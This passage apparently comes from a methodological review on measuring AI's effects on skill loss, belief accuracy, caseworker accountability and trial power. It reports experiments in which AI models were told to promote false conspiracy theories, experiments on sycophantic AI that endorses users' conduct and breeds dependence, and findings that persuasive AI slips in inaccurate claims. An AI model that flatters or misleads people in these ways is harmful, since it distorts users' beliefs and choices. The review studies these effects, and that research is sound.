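where *K*₀ is what a person can do unaided at the start and *K*₁ is what they can do unaided after a period of use. Trials measure this for at most about a thousand people at a time. Fan does not conclude that AI is eroding skills across the population, only that nobody has the data to tell.

Yao shows how misleading records can be. He followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, and looked for a pattern that AI help would leave, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among users with no link to two elite contests that ban AI, those who showed the pattern more strongly tended to improve their ratings slightly more slowly. But among recent entrants who had reached one of those contests, a larger shift towards the pattern went with higher team scores. Yao attributes this to the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI and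 so let through people who had used it to practise and kept out those who had used it to avoid practising. However, he could not observe AI use directly, and programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt as they get better.

Supervised tests can provide some of what the records lack. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, students on an online mathematics platform began to answer word problems faster than graph problems, which are harder to give to a chatbot. The times diverged in unsupervised assessments but not in supervised ones, so the students had probably not become quicker at mathematics.

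Fan proposes to connect the two kinds of data. Students who consent would first take a test, then use an ordinary assistant in their courses. A classifier, checked against human judgement, would label which parts of the thinking, such as planning or checking, the student did in each exchange. The researchers would link these labels to results on tests taken without AI, both soon afterwards and after a delay. These tests would include new kinds of problem. In a separate experiment, the researchers would randomly assign students to an assistant that supplies either answers, hints, feedback on the student's attempt, or an evaluation of it.

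Random assignment is essential, as a course on mathematical proofs shows. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), researchers gave some students access to AI earlier than others. Those students got higher homework marks but did not differ significantly from the others on the next exam, taken without AI. Later, when students chose for themselves, those with less confidence in their abilities used AI more, and heavier use went with lower exam scores. Records linked to exams would have shown only that last association, which could have come from the students' earlier difficulties. Some of this work could start soon, because the big AI companies already offer learning modes that guide students instead of answering outright. Fan found no evaluation published by mid-2026 of whether any of these modes improves learning.

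### A lost skill or a missing tool?

People usually do worse when they lose a useful tool, and this alone isn't a harm. A fall in performance can also mean that a skill has faded or never formed, or that the person is distracted by the loss itself (a withdrawal cost). Here are invented scores for three translators who each score 90 with AI and would score 70 without it if they had never used it:

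| What the translator has lost | First day without AI | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tool | 70 | 70 |
| The tool and some skill | 60 | 60 |
| The tool and, for a while, concentration | 60 | 70 |

People can do worse when the AI is taken away even if they have lost no skill, so comparing their work with and without it can't reveal a lost skill. Researchers also need to know how well people would do alone if they had never used the AI, either from a test before they started or from a randomly assigned group that went without. The earlier test matters most when people choose whether to use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

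To tell a lost skill from withdrawal, researchers need to test people again after some time and ask them daily about craving and distress. The table assumes that the translators do no translating between the two tests. If they do, a faded skill may recover through practice and look like withdrawal, so researchers should also record how much people practise.

The colonoscopy study mentioned earlier comes closest to showing the loss of an established skill, because it compared doctors' unaided work before and after AI was introduced. According to Yao, doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before AI arrived and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards, a drop of about a fifth. He also cites a call centre where the AI assistant sometimes failed. During these outages, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, which suggests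 they had learned from it. Neither study randomly assigned the removal of the AI, and the call-centre result concerns speed, not the quality of the help.

For most long-standing users, nobody recorded a starting score like the 70, and a deactivation study can't recover it because both groups have the same history with AI. The study can still show whether a skill comes back. If Zhao and colleagues had given both groups a supervised writing test at the end, a better result from the two-week group would have suggested that ordinary AI use had been impairing their writing. The researchers' surveys found no average worsening of mood over the two weeks, which is some evidence about withdrawal. But participants could still have had a bad first few days, and people who refused to take part might have been distressed by stopping.

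## Testing for distorted beliefs and weakened accountability

To find out whether someone has lost a skill, researchers have to set them a task without the AI. Beliefs are easier to measure, because people can report them before and after a conversation. It is harder to tell whether a changed belief has become less accurate, and measuring persuasion alone doesn't show this.

### Measuring a change in belief

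A full test has five steps:

1. Participants state a belief and rate from 0 to 100 how sure they are that it is true.
2. The researchers randomly assign them to a conversation with the AI or to a comparison, such as a conversation about something unrelated.
3. Participants rate the belief again.
4. Weeks or months later they rate it once more, and ideally make a decision that depends on it.
5. The researchers score the ratings against a known answer.

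Even the timing of the first rating matters. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, points out that explaining a belief can make people reflect on it or notice gaps in their understanding. If someone rates her belief at 80 but would rate it at 72 after writing out her reasons, it has dropped 8 points before the AI has replied. If the comparison group also writes out its reasons after the first rating, the shift happens in both groups and cancels out.

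For the scoring, let *p* be how sure someone is, written as a number from 0 to 1, and let *t* be 1 if the belief is true and 0 if it is false. The Brier score, a standard measure in forecasting, is (*p* − *t*)², so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The change in a person's error is

(*p*(after) − *t*)² − (*p*(before) − *t*)²

A positive change means the belief has become less accurate. The AI's causal effect on accuracy is the average change in the AI group minus the average change in the comparison group.

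### Equal persuasion, opposite effects

Four experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, show why the last step is needed. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and told an AI to argue either for it or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with almost no safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. The AI was about equally persuasive in both directions, but an automatic fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. For someone who starts out 55% sure of a false theory, a rise to 69% worsens the Brier score from 0.30 to 0.48, while a fall to 43% improves it to 0.18.

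Participants' impressions would have been a poor guide to which conversation had harmed them. They gave the AI that promoted the theory higher ratings for informativeness and strength of argument, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it.

Fact-checking the AI's claims one by one would not have been enough either, because many conversations that raised belief in a false theory would have passed. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. The model could use true sentences to support a false conclusion by picking out suggestive facts and leaving out the context. In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, and it raised belief by just 4.6 points, partly because it did not argue for the theory at all in 14.8% of conversations.

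The fourth experiment compared newer models and added a measure closer to behaviour. Participants also wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to share it. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote the theory. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. The share of people willing to post in favour of a theory fell by 23.9 percentage points when the AI argued against it, but rose by at most about 9 points when any model argued for it. Apparently people can come to believe something without being ready to say it in public, so a team that measures only beliefs may overestimate how far a false belief will spread.

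These models had instructions to mislead, so the experiments show what AI can do to beliefs, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. They also can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted. After the last rating in the first experiment, Costello and colleagues told participants about the deception and had the AI correct its false claims, which brought belief down to 5.8 points below where it had started. Debriefing participants was right, but it removed the belief that a follow-up would have measured.

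### Weeks and months later

Researchers can wait longer when the beliefs are ordinary political opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed UK policies by text with an AI or with human persuaders, some of whom were champion debaters. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the 4,055 participants rated the policies again. Among them, the AI had originally moved opinions by 12.9 points, and 1.9 points of that remained (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

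*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier set of experiments, found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. The two studies used different models, so their results can't be combined into one decay curve, but in both, most of the effect of one conversation wore off. Neither shows what happens when someone returns to the same chatbot every day and may be persuaded again before the previous effect has faded.

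These shifts shouldn't be called distortion, because there is no known answer to whether a government should adopt a policy. But the factual claims that people pick up along the way can be checked. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

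In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims made by AI models and rated 81% as accurate. Telling the models to argue with facts and evidence made them more persuasive, but it also cut the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for one version of GPT-4o. Telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The falsehoods therefore look like a by-product of producing many claims quickly. Someone could leave such a conversation with a defensible opinion and ten new "facts", four of them wrong. To test for distortion directly, researchers could ask users some weeks later about the specific claims the AI got wrong.

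The fourth step also calls for a decision, because people's actions can differ from their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured real petition signing and donations as well as attitudes. In that study, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat. When the same people made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect.

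A change in belief can also carry over to other subjects. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,042 people who held conspiratorial views about the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A conversation with an AI lowered their belief by 7.5 points compared with an unrelated conversation, and by 6.5 points compared with reading a list of the known facts. About a month later, 872 of them answered questions about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. Those who had talked with the AI about Kirk were no less inclined to see a conspiracy there (a difference of −0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.3 to 2.4). They scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, but the confidence interval for that difference barely excluded zero.

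Since a weak carry-over is hard to detect in a comparison of whole groups, the researchers had planned a second analysis:

*B*(later) = *a* + *k* · *B*(after) + *m* · *B*(before) + error

*B* is the strength of belief, and *k* estimates how far a change during the first session still shows at the follow-up, whatever caused the change. The estimate uses differences within each group as well as between them, which makes it more sensitive but gives up some of the protection of random assignment. People who are generally open to correction may change their minds more in the first session and also be less drawn to the next theory, in which case *k* would be positive even if nothing carried over. Costello and colleagues consider confounding unlikely because the first two ratings were minutes apart, but they treat this kind of result as only suggestive, so the group comparison should count for more.

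This study also shows the limits of scoring beliefs against the truth, because the facts may still be unknown days after an event. Less belief in a cover-up is more accurate only if there was no cover-up, and the researchers could not be certain of that when they ran the experiment.

### Accuracy with and without the AI

News items with known origins avoid this problem. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, showed 67 people headline-image pairs, half of them real and half AI-generated, over a month. Participants judged each item, discussed it with a GPT-4o chatbot that could search the web, and judged it again. The discussions improved their accuracy by 21% on average. But the researchers had first removed the 6 items out of 55 that the chatbot got wrong, so the gain would presumably be smaller with a chatbot that made its usual errors.

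After each set of discussions, participants judged new items alone. By the fourth week, their accuracy was 15.3% lower than at the start, and the researchers warn that AI help may weaken people's ability to spot fakes. The evidence is weak. All 67 people used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group to rule out the possibility that the later items were harder or that people had grown bored. Each test had only four new items. Participants also judged items alone *before* the discussions in each session, and their accuracy on those did not change significantly. If their skill had faded, both scores should have dropped. A simpler explanation is that people put in less effort just after the chatbot had been doing the work, much as people in the fractions experiments skipped more problems once their AI panel disappeared.

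### Advice that takes the user's side

Many of the beliefs people bring to a chatbot concern their own conduct, where the truth is harder to establish. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. Two of the experiments had appeared in a 2025 preprint of the same title. In the first and second experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum whose users had agreed that the person was in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the person's actions. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with an AI that took their side or one that didn't.

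After the live conversation, people whose AI had taken their side felt more in the right (by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale) and were less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship (by 0.49 points). They also trusted the AI more and were 13% more inclined to come back to it with similar questions. In letters to the other person, 50% of participants with the flattering AI apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. People who were told that the advice came from an AI rather than a human trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much.

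Whether these people's beliefs became less accurate depends on who was in the right. In the imagined dilemmas, the forum's verdict can stand in for the truth, and the flattering reply clearly moved people away from it. The live conversations had no such verdict. Some of the 800 had probably been treated badly, and for them not apologizing may have been reasonable. The live experiment, though more realistic, is therefore weaker evidence of distortion. Researchers could fix this by asking the other person in each dispute for their account, or by showing both accounts to a panel.

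The live experiment also can't show how much of the difference between its two groups came from flattery and how much from criticism. The second AI disapproved of what people had done, because Cheng and colleagues found that participants often took neutral replies as approval. Based on their percentages, ratings of how right people felt averaged about 5.2 with the flattering AI and 4.2 with the critical one. If people who had talked to nobody would have averaged 5.2, the flattering AI changed nothing and the critical one made people doubt themselves. If they would have averaged 4.2, flattery caused the whole difference.

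A later result makes it more likely that criticism accounts for part of the gap. In a preregistered experiment with 1,099 people, run alongside their three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more than users of the neutral one did, and they were no less able to take that person's perspective. People can feel more in the right without thinking worse of anyone else, so this result is compatible with the earlier finding, but it is a reason not to assume that flattery turns people against their friends. An experiment that included all three AIs and a group without any, and asked everyone the same questions, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

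### Three parts of accountability

Suppose a city office decides on claims for housing benefit. An AI drafts each decision, and a caseworker approves it or sends it back. Her accountability has three parts: whether she checks the draft, whether she feels answerable for the decision, and whether anyone holds her to account if it is wrong. One part can be present without another. She may feel fully responsible for decisions when she barely reads the drafts, or check every draft carefully in an office where nobody would hold her to account for a mistake.

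Planted errors, such as a wrong income figure or a rule that doesn't apply, measure the first part. The share of them that the reviewer stops is the catch rate. It means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of correct drafts that the same reviewer sends back. Here are two invented reviewers:

| | Wrong drafts stopped | Correct drafts sent back |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 80% | 10% |
| Reviewer B | 60% | 2% |

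A looks like the more careful of the two. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks of this kind, separates the ability to tell right from wrong from the readiness to object. Its measure of ability is

*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A scores 2.1 and B scores 2.3, so B is slightly better at telling good drafts from bad ones, and A is just quicker to object. If 20 drafts in 1,000 are wrong, A stops 16 of them and sends back 98 good ones, while B stops 12 and sends back about 20. Which is preferable depends on what a wrong refusal does to a tenant and what a delay does.

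A falling catch rate isn't a harm in itself either. If B catches 60% of a model's 20 errors in 1,000 drafts, 8 wrong decisions get through. If a better model makes only 5 errors and B relaxes until she catches 30% of them, 3 or 4 get through. The danger comes in an unusual week, such as when the rules change and the AI gets 100 drafts in 1,000 wrong. A reviewer who has relaxed to 30% then lets 70 through, compared with 40 for one who still catches 60%.

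How to interpret a catch rate depends on how often errors appear and how much effort it takes to object to them. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong, and people who meet that many errors have good reason to stay alert. A test meant to predict everyday checking needs errors about as rare as real ones. At 1 in 50, a reviewer has to read 600 drafts to meet 12 errors, and if she catches 9 of them, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. As in the data-labelling experiment, people may also let a mistake stand because correcting it takes effort, so a missing correction doesn't prove that someone missed the error. A button for flagging a doubt without having to fix the error would show the difference.

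### Who answers for the result?

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* summarizes a 2025 *Nature* paper by Köbis and colleagues. People who could gain money by lying were more dishonest when they delegated the decision to an AI than when they made it themselves. Dishonesty was much higher when people set the AI a goal or chose its training data than when they had to write explicit rules, probably because someone who only sets a goal never has to spell out the lie.

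That suggests that AI makes people feel less answerable. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* suggests the opposite. In the first of its four studies, described earlier, people gave themselves more responsibility for a case of discrimination when their teammate was an AI. The later studies found the same effect when people judged somebody else. In a story about serious misconduct in bank lending, participants gave the human team member 65.6 out of 100 points for responsibility when the teammate was an AI and 51.4 when the teammate was another human. The gap was almost as large for a mere filing error. Participants saw the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, and this statistically accounted for the effect. None of the four studies was preregistered, and all used hypothetical cases from a bank's loan department.

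*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) varied how much autonomy the AI had. About 160 people read a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 86.7 out of 100 and the AI's at 47.4. When the user had only asked the AI to make money and it chose the method, the ratings were 49.7 for the user and 73.7 for the AI. Another experiment swapped the roles of human and AI, and participants then saw the human as the main cause even though the actions were the same. Mentioning the AI's developer reduced the responsibility people assigned to the user but not to the AI.

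These results are more consistent than they first appear. The loan stories don't show who made the mistake, and readers seem to picture the AI as a tool that follows instructions. Carro and Lagnado found that people blame the human in that situation. In their second version of the story, the user sets a goal and leaves the means to the AI, much as the delegators in the lying experiments gave vague instructions. Someone who expects to escape blame that way may be right, at least with onlookers like these. But the user in the story had an innocent goal, and onlookers might be harsher on someone who hoped the AI would cheat. If this reading is correct, people will hold the human less responsible as AI systems make more decisions themselves, and the finding from the loan stories may not last.

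Higher ratings of responsibility may also have no consequences. In the punishment experiment described earlier, people who followed an AI's advice were rated more responsible than people who followed a human's, but they were not punished more. Punishment depended instead on what the advice recommended. Evaluators had to give up some of their own money to punish anyone. Compared with selfish people who had received no advice, they punished those who had followed selfish advice less and those who had ignored generous advice more.

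| Experiment | What the AI does | Who judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Köbis and colleagues | Carries out instructions | Nobody; people could lie for money | More lying, above all with vague instructions |
| *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* | Gives advice | Evaluators who pay to punish | Same punishment as after human advice |
| *AI-Induced Human Responsibility* | Works as a teammate | Participants imagining a mistake | More responsibility for the human |
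| Carro and Lagnado | Follows an order or picks the method | Readers of a story | More blame for whoever chose the method |

None of these experiments measures all three parts in the same people, and none follows anyone at work. A loan officer in an imagined scenario has no manager, no backlog and no memory of 500 earlier drafts that were all fine. Real reviewers learn over months whether they face consequences for errors, and that may affect their checking far more than any belief about how autonomous machines are.

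### A study in a benefits office

The housing office could fill this gap with an experiment. Suppose it has 96 caseworkers in 24 teams, who until now have approved drafts written by junior colleagues. The researchers randomly assign whole teams, because people who sit together copy one another's habits. For six months, eight teams continue approving their colleagues' drafts, eight approve drafts written by an AI, and eight must enter their own decision and a one-line reason before they see the AI's draft. The first group shows how people check drafts written by a human, so a difference between the first two groups is an effect of the switch to AI and not of approving other people's work. The third group tests whether having caseworkers decide first could be a remedy.

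In all three groups, about 1 draft in 50 contains a planted error of a kind that both juniors and the AI make. The software holds these letters back, so no tenant receives one. Caseworkers know that some drafts contain planted errors, but not which ones. Individual results go to the researchers, not to managers, because people who fear for their jobs would not check drafts as they normally do. At 30 drafts a week, each caseworker receives about 16 drafts with planted errors in six months. The researchers measure catch rates and false alarms in the two months before the switch as well as after it. They also record whether the reviewer opened the tenant's documents before approving the draft.

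For the second part of accountability, caseworkers rate once a month how answerable they feel for one decision from the past week. They then explain that decision to an appeals officer, who doesn't know which group they are in and scores the explanation against the file. This is a stricter test than asking for reasons in general, because a caseworker who never opened the documents will struggle to say what was in them. For the third part, which needs no questionnaire, the researchers look at appeals that tenants win. They record who had to correct the decision, whether a manager discussed it with the caseworker, and whether the office's report names a person or only "the system".

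Planted errors cover only the mistakes that the researchers thought of, so experienced staff from another office also decide a random sample of real cases afresh. The main outcome is the share of wrong decisions that reach tenants. In the last week, the researchers plant a cluster of drafts that all apply an outdated rule and measure how long it takes someone to report the problem.

Suppose that at the end, the teams with AI drafts catch 40% of planted errors and the teams with human drafts catch 60%, while both feel equally accountable. A survey alone would have missed this difference. If fewer wrong decisions still reach tenants because the AI makes fewer mistakes than the juniors did, the office is better off on ordinary days. The cluster of outdated drafts would then show how much protection the office has given up for days when many drafts are wrong at once.

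## Sample size, dropout and cost

The housing office has only 96 caseworkers, so its experiment could easily miss a real effect. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, and before recruiting they need to work out how many participants that requires.

### The basic calculation

Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials*, give the standard formula. For two groups of equal size and a power of 80%, the number of people in each group is

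*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the effect in SD units. With *n* people in each group, chance alone typically moves the difference between the two averages by √(2/*n*) SD, which is its standard error. (The 2 appears because both averages contain random error.) Researchers call a difference significant at the usual 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, about half of all studies would fall short of the threshold by bad luck. For 80% of them to pass it, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. So *d* must be at least 2.8 × √(2/*n*), and solving for *n* gives the formula.

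| Effect to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.3 SD | 175 |
| 0.2 SD | 392 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 |
| 0.06 SD | 4,360 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes a sample four times as large. This matters because many of the effects researchers have found in trials lasting weeks are small, between 0.1 and 0.2 SD.

Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. They planned to detect an effect of at least 0.3 SD and expected 20% of participants to drop out. They recruited 625 people, and 500 finished. A simple comparison of two groups of 250 can reliably detect an effect of 0.25 SD. But the effect on loneliness was about 0.10 SD, which the same comparison has only a 20% chance of detecting.

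### Getting more from each participant

Zhao and colleagues detected the effect anyway, partly because they did more than compare the groups once at the end. Adjusting for baseline scores, as the French team also planned to do, multiplies the required sample by 1 − *ρ*², where *ρ* is the correlation between baseline and later scores. With a correlation of 0.7, the required sample falls from 1,570 people per group to about 800.

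A correlation of 0.7 may be optimistic. Across 20 health trials, Walters and colleagues found an average of 0.50, which reduces the required sample by only a quarter, and correlations were lower when the surveys were further apart. Subtracting each person's baseline score is less efficient than adjusting for it. Subtraction multiplies the required sample by 2 − 2*ρ*, so with a correlation of 0.3 a study would need 40% more people than if it ignored the baseline.

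Surveying people several times after the trial starts also helps, because a bad day affects one survey but not all of them. If researchers average *m* follow-up surveys that correlate with one another at *r*, the multiplier becomes

(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) / *m* − *ρ*²

If all correlations are 0.7, averaging four follow-up surveys and adjusting for a baseline survey reduces the variance to 0.285 times that of a single unadjusted survey, and about 450 people per group are enough. This saving assumes that the effect is equally large in every follow-up. If the effect takes two weeks to build up, including the early surveys in the average dilutes it.

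Zhao and colleagues had four such surveys during the break. Their result for loneliness implies a standard error of about 0.045 SD, roughly half that of the simple comparison. They therefore had about 60% power to detect an effect of 0.1 SD, versus about 20% with the simple comparison.

Randomizing whole teams, as in the housing office, increases the sample needed. Colleagues resemble one another, so four caseworkers from one team provide less information than four from different teams. *Power calculations*, a guide from the randomized-trials research centre J-PAL, gives the required increase as a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC, where *m* is the team size and the ICC is the share of the variation that lies between teams. With teams of four and an ICC of 0.1, the factor is 1.3. If caseworkers' catch rates have a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, the office's 32 caseworkers per group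 can reliably detect a difference of about 19 points. That is just enough to detect the imagined drop from 60% to 40%, but the office would probably miss a drop to 50% unless the baseline scores improved precision a lot.

### Why small studies overstate effects

Suppose the true effect is 0.1 SD and researchers compare two groups of 250 once. Their estimate has to exceed 0.175 SD to be significant, so any significant estimate in the right direction will be at least 75% larger than the true effect.

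Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026), in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, simulated studies of a true effect of 0.5 SD. The significant estimates averaged 1.13 times the true effect at 80% power, 1.29 times at 60% power and 2.12 times at 20% power.

By this reasoning, the 0.10 SD that Zhao and colleagues found may be somewhat too high. But the bias comes from looking only at significant results, and they had named loneliness as a main outcome in advance and also reported the outcomes that did not change. The literature as a whole is more selective. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) cites a comparison of psychology articles in which 96% of standard articles supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of articles that journals had accepted before anyone knew the results.

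Collecting data until the result is significant makes false alarms more likely. When Patra and Jha simulated studies of a treatment with no effect and checked each study's results 100 times as data came in, 37.6% of the studies showed a significant effect at least once. Researchers who want to stop early need a method designed for repeated checks.

### Participants who don't follow the instructions

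If only 81% of a group complies, an effect of 0.1 SD shrinks to 0.081 SD across the group, and the required sample grows by a factor of 1/0.81², from 1,570 to about 2,390 per group. Compared with full compliance, the required sample is 4 times as large when half the group complies and 16 times as large when a quarter does, according to the World Bank's *Power Calculations 101*.

People in the comparison group who use AI against instructions narrow the gap in AI use between the groups as much as people in the AI group who don't use it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the comparison group broke the rules, so the gap could have been at most 65 percentage points, and a full study would have needed at least 2.4 times as many people as one with full compliance.

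This rule assumes that people who comply would be affected as much as people who don't. In the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*, the economist David McKenzie describes a study whose power falls from 99.7% to 64.7% when only half the group takes part. If those who take part are the half with the most to gain, it falls only to 90.4%. In a trial that takes AI away, however, the most dependent users are probably the most likely to lapse. If stopping would also have changed their lives the most, the trial loses more power than the rule predicts.

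The 81% compliance rate comes from the deactivation study by Zhao and colleagues. A single message to ChatGPT counted as a lapse, so many of the other 19% may have mostly kept to the break. The study's 0.10 SD already includes people who lapsed, so a team that plans around it and expects similar compliance should not correct for dilution again.

### When one group loses more people

Dropout shrinks the sample, but researchers can compensate by recruiting more people. Fréget and colleagues, for example, planned to recruit 10,000 people so that 8,000 would finish. Dropout that is uneven across groups is worse because it can make groups that started out alike differ, and recruiting more people doesn't remove that difference.

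*Good Question!* (2026), an experiment on positive feedback for questions posted online, shows how dropout can make groups less comparable. The researchers lost 32.8% of the comparison group and 28.5% of the group with the most treatment, mainly because questions disappeared from the site. Unanswered questions were more likely to disappear, so 20.7% of the surviving comparison questions already had an answer at the start, against 13.8% in the treated group.

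In the deactivation study, the comparison group was asked to stop using AI for only one day, to keep people from dropping out. Even so, only 74.3% of that group finished, compared with 85.9% of the two-week group. The bonuses may have contributed to the gap, since people could earn $80 for two weeks without AI and $5.71 for one day.

The main analysis used every answer that participants gave, including those from people who later left. It assumes that the missing answers are *missing at random*, meaning that people who left would have answered like people who stayed and had the same characteristics and earlier answers. The assumption fails if, say, some people in the one-day comparison group made new friends after their last survey and became too busy to answer the next one. That group would then look lonelier than it really was, and giving up AI would seem to help more than it did.

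We can't test this assumption with the available data, but we can calculate how wrong it would have to be for the whole effect of 0.10 SD to disappear. About 26% of the one-day group is missing. If dropouts from the two-week group resembled those who stayed, the missing people from the one-day group would have to be 0.39 SD less lonely than similar people who stayed. That difference would be large but not impossible.

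A stricter method, named after the economist David Lee, makes no assumption about how the missing people felt. Out of every 100 people in each group, about 86 finished in one and 74 in the other. So roughly 12 of the 86 finished only because of the group they were in. Nobody knows which 12, so the researchers consider the two extremes:

1. They remove the loneliest 13.6% of finishers from the fuller group (36 of the 263 people) and compare the groups again.
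2. They put these people back, remove the 36 *least* lonely finishers instead, and compare once more.

Apart from sampling error, the true effect on people who would have finished in either group lies between the two results. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, each removal shifts the group's average by about 0.25 SD. The estimate of −0.10 SD then becomes a range from −0.35 to +0.15 SD, which includes both no effect and a small harm from giving up AI. Using baseline scores would narrow the range, but probably not enough to exclude zero.

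These are extreme cases, and the extra finishers are very unlikely to have been exactly the 36 loneliest people. Zhao and colleagues also got similar estimates when they gave more weight to finishers who resembled the dropouts. Still, the result depends on an assumption about the people who left. The bounds also assume that the two-week break did not drive out anyone who would have stayed for the one-day version, but some people surely find two weeks without AI too hard.

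Bounds are more useful when few people leave and the effect is large. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 3.5% to 5% of participants dropped out after the conversation started. Dropout was uneven in two of the four studies, but the AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders even at the least favourable bound.

Dropout can bias a comparison even when similar numbers of people leave each group. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 12 people left the chatbot group and 16 left the comparison group. If the 12 left because the chatbot upset them and the 16 left because they were bored, the people remaining in the two groups would no longer be comparable.

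### Rare harms

Suppose that 0.15% of users have a mental-health crisis in a given month, and that a new model raises this to 0.20%. In a service with 100 million users, that is 50,000 more people in crisis every month. For outcomes that either happen or don't, the formula becomes

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

If the probability of a crisis is 0.0015 in one group and 0.0020 in the other, a trial needs about 110,000 people in each group to detect the difference. With 1,000 people per group, the expected number of crises would be 1.5 in the first group and 2 in the second.

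Seeing no cases of a harm is also weak evidence that it doesn't occur. If none of *n* people suffers the harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). In the four-week trial of friendlier and colder models by Kirk and colleagues, the 1,996 participants could press a "Report Harm" button during every conversation, and they used it only for technical problems. That result is compatible with a harm rate of up to 0.15%, or 150,000 people among 100 million users.

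Relying on volunteers makes rare severe harm even harder to detect. People in a crisis rarely sign up for a month of surveys, and someone who starts to do badly may leave before the final measurement. Kirk and colleagues note that they studied the general population, and that reports of mental-health crises suggest explicit harm is possible for vulnerable users. So even a well-run trial of a few thousand volunteers cannot rule out such harm.

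Recruiting people at higher risk reduces the sample size needed. If their risk is ten times as high, so that the new model raises it from 1.5% to 2.0%, about 11,000 people per group are enough. That is still far more than in most trials, and only companies with very many users could easily recruit that many.

### Several outcomes and subgroups

When a team has several main outcomes, the simplest guard against false alarms is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of outcomes. With five outcomes the threshold is 1%, so the 1.96 in the formula becomes 2.58, and detecting a 0.1 SD difference takes about 2,340 people per group instead of 1,570. Related outcomes, such as loneliness and meals eaten alone, tend to produce false alarms together, so this correction is stricter than necessary. Fréget and colleagues planned to use the Romano–Wolf method, which estimates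 from the data how strongly the outcomes are correlated and corrects only as much as needed.

The way researchers group their outcomes can decide whether a result counts as significant. Zhao and colleagues registered loneliness and emotional state as two separate hypotheses and did not correct for testing both. The loneliness result had a *p*-value of 0.028, which a Bonferroni correction for the pair would double to 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Their choice was reasonable, since they made it beforehand, but the result's dependence on it is another reason to want a larger study.

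Comparing subgroups takes even larger samples. Testing whether an AI affects lonely people more than others means comparing two effects, each estimated from half the sample. This doubles the standard error, so detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between the two effects takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of 0.1 SD. Even with 8,000 people, the French team could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.12 SD or more between the effects on lonelier and less lonely participants.

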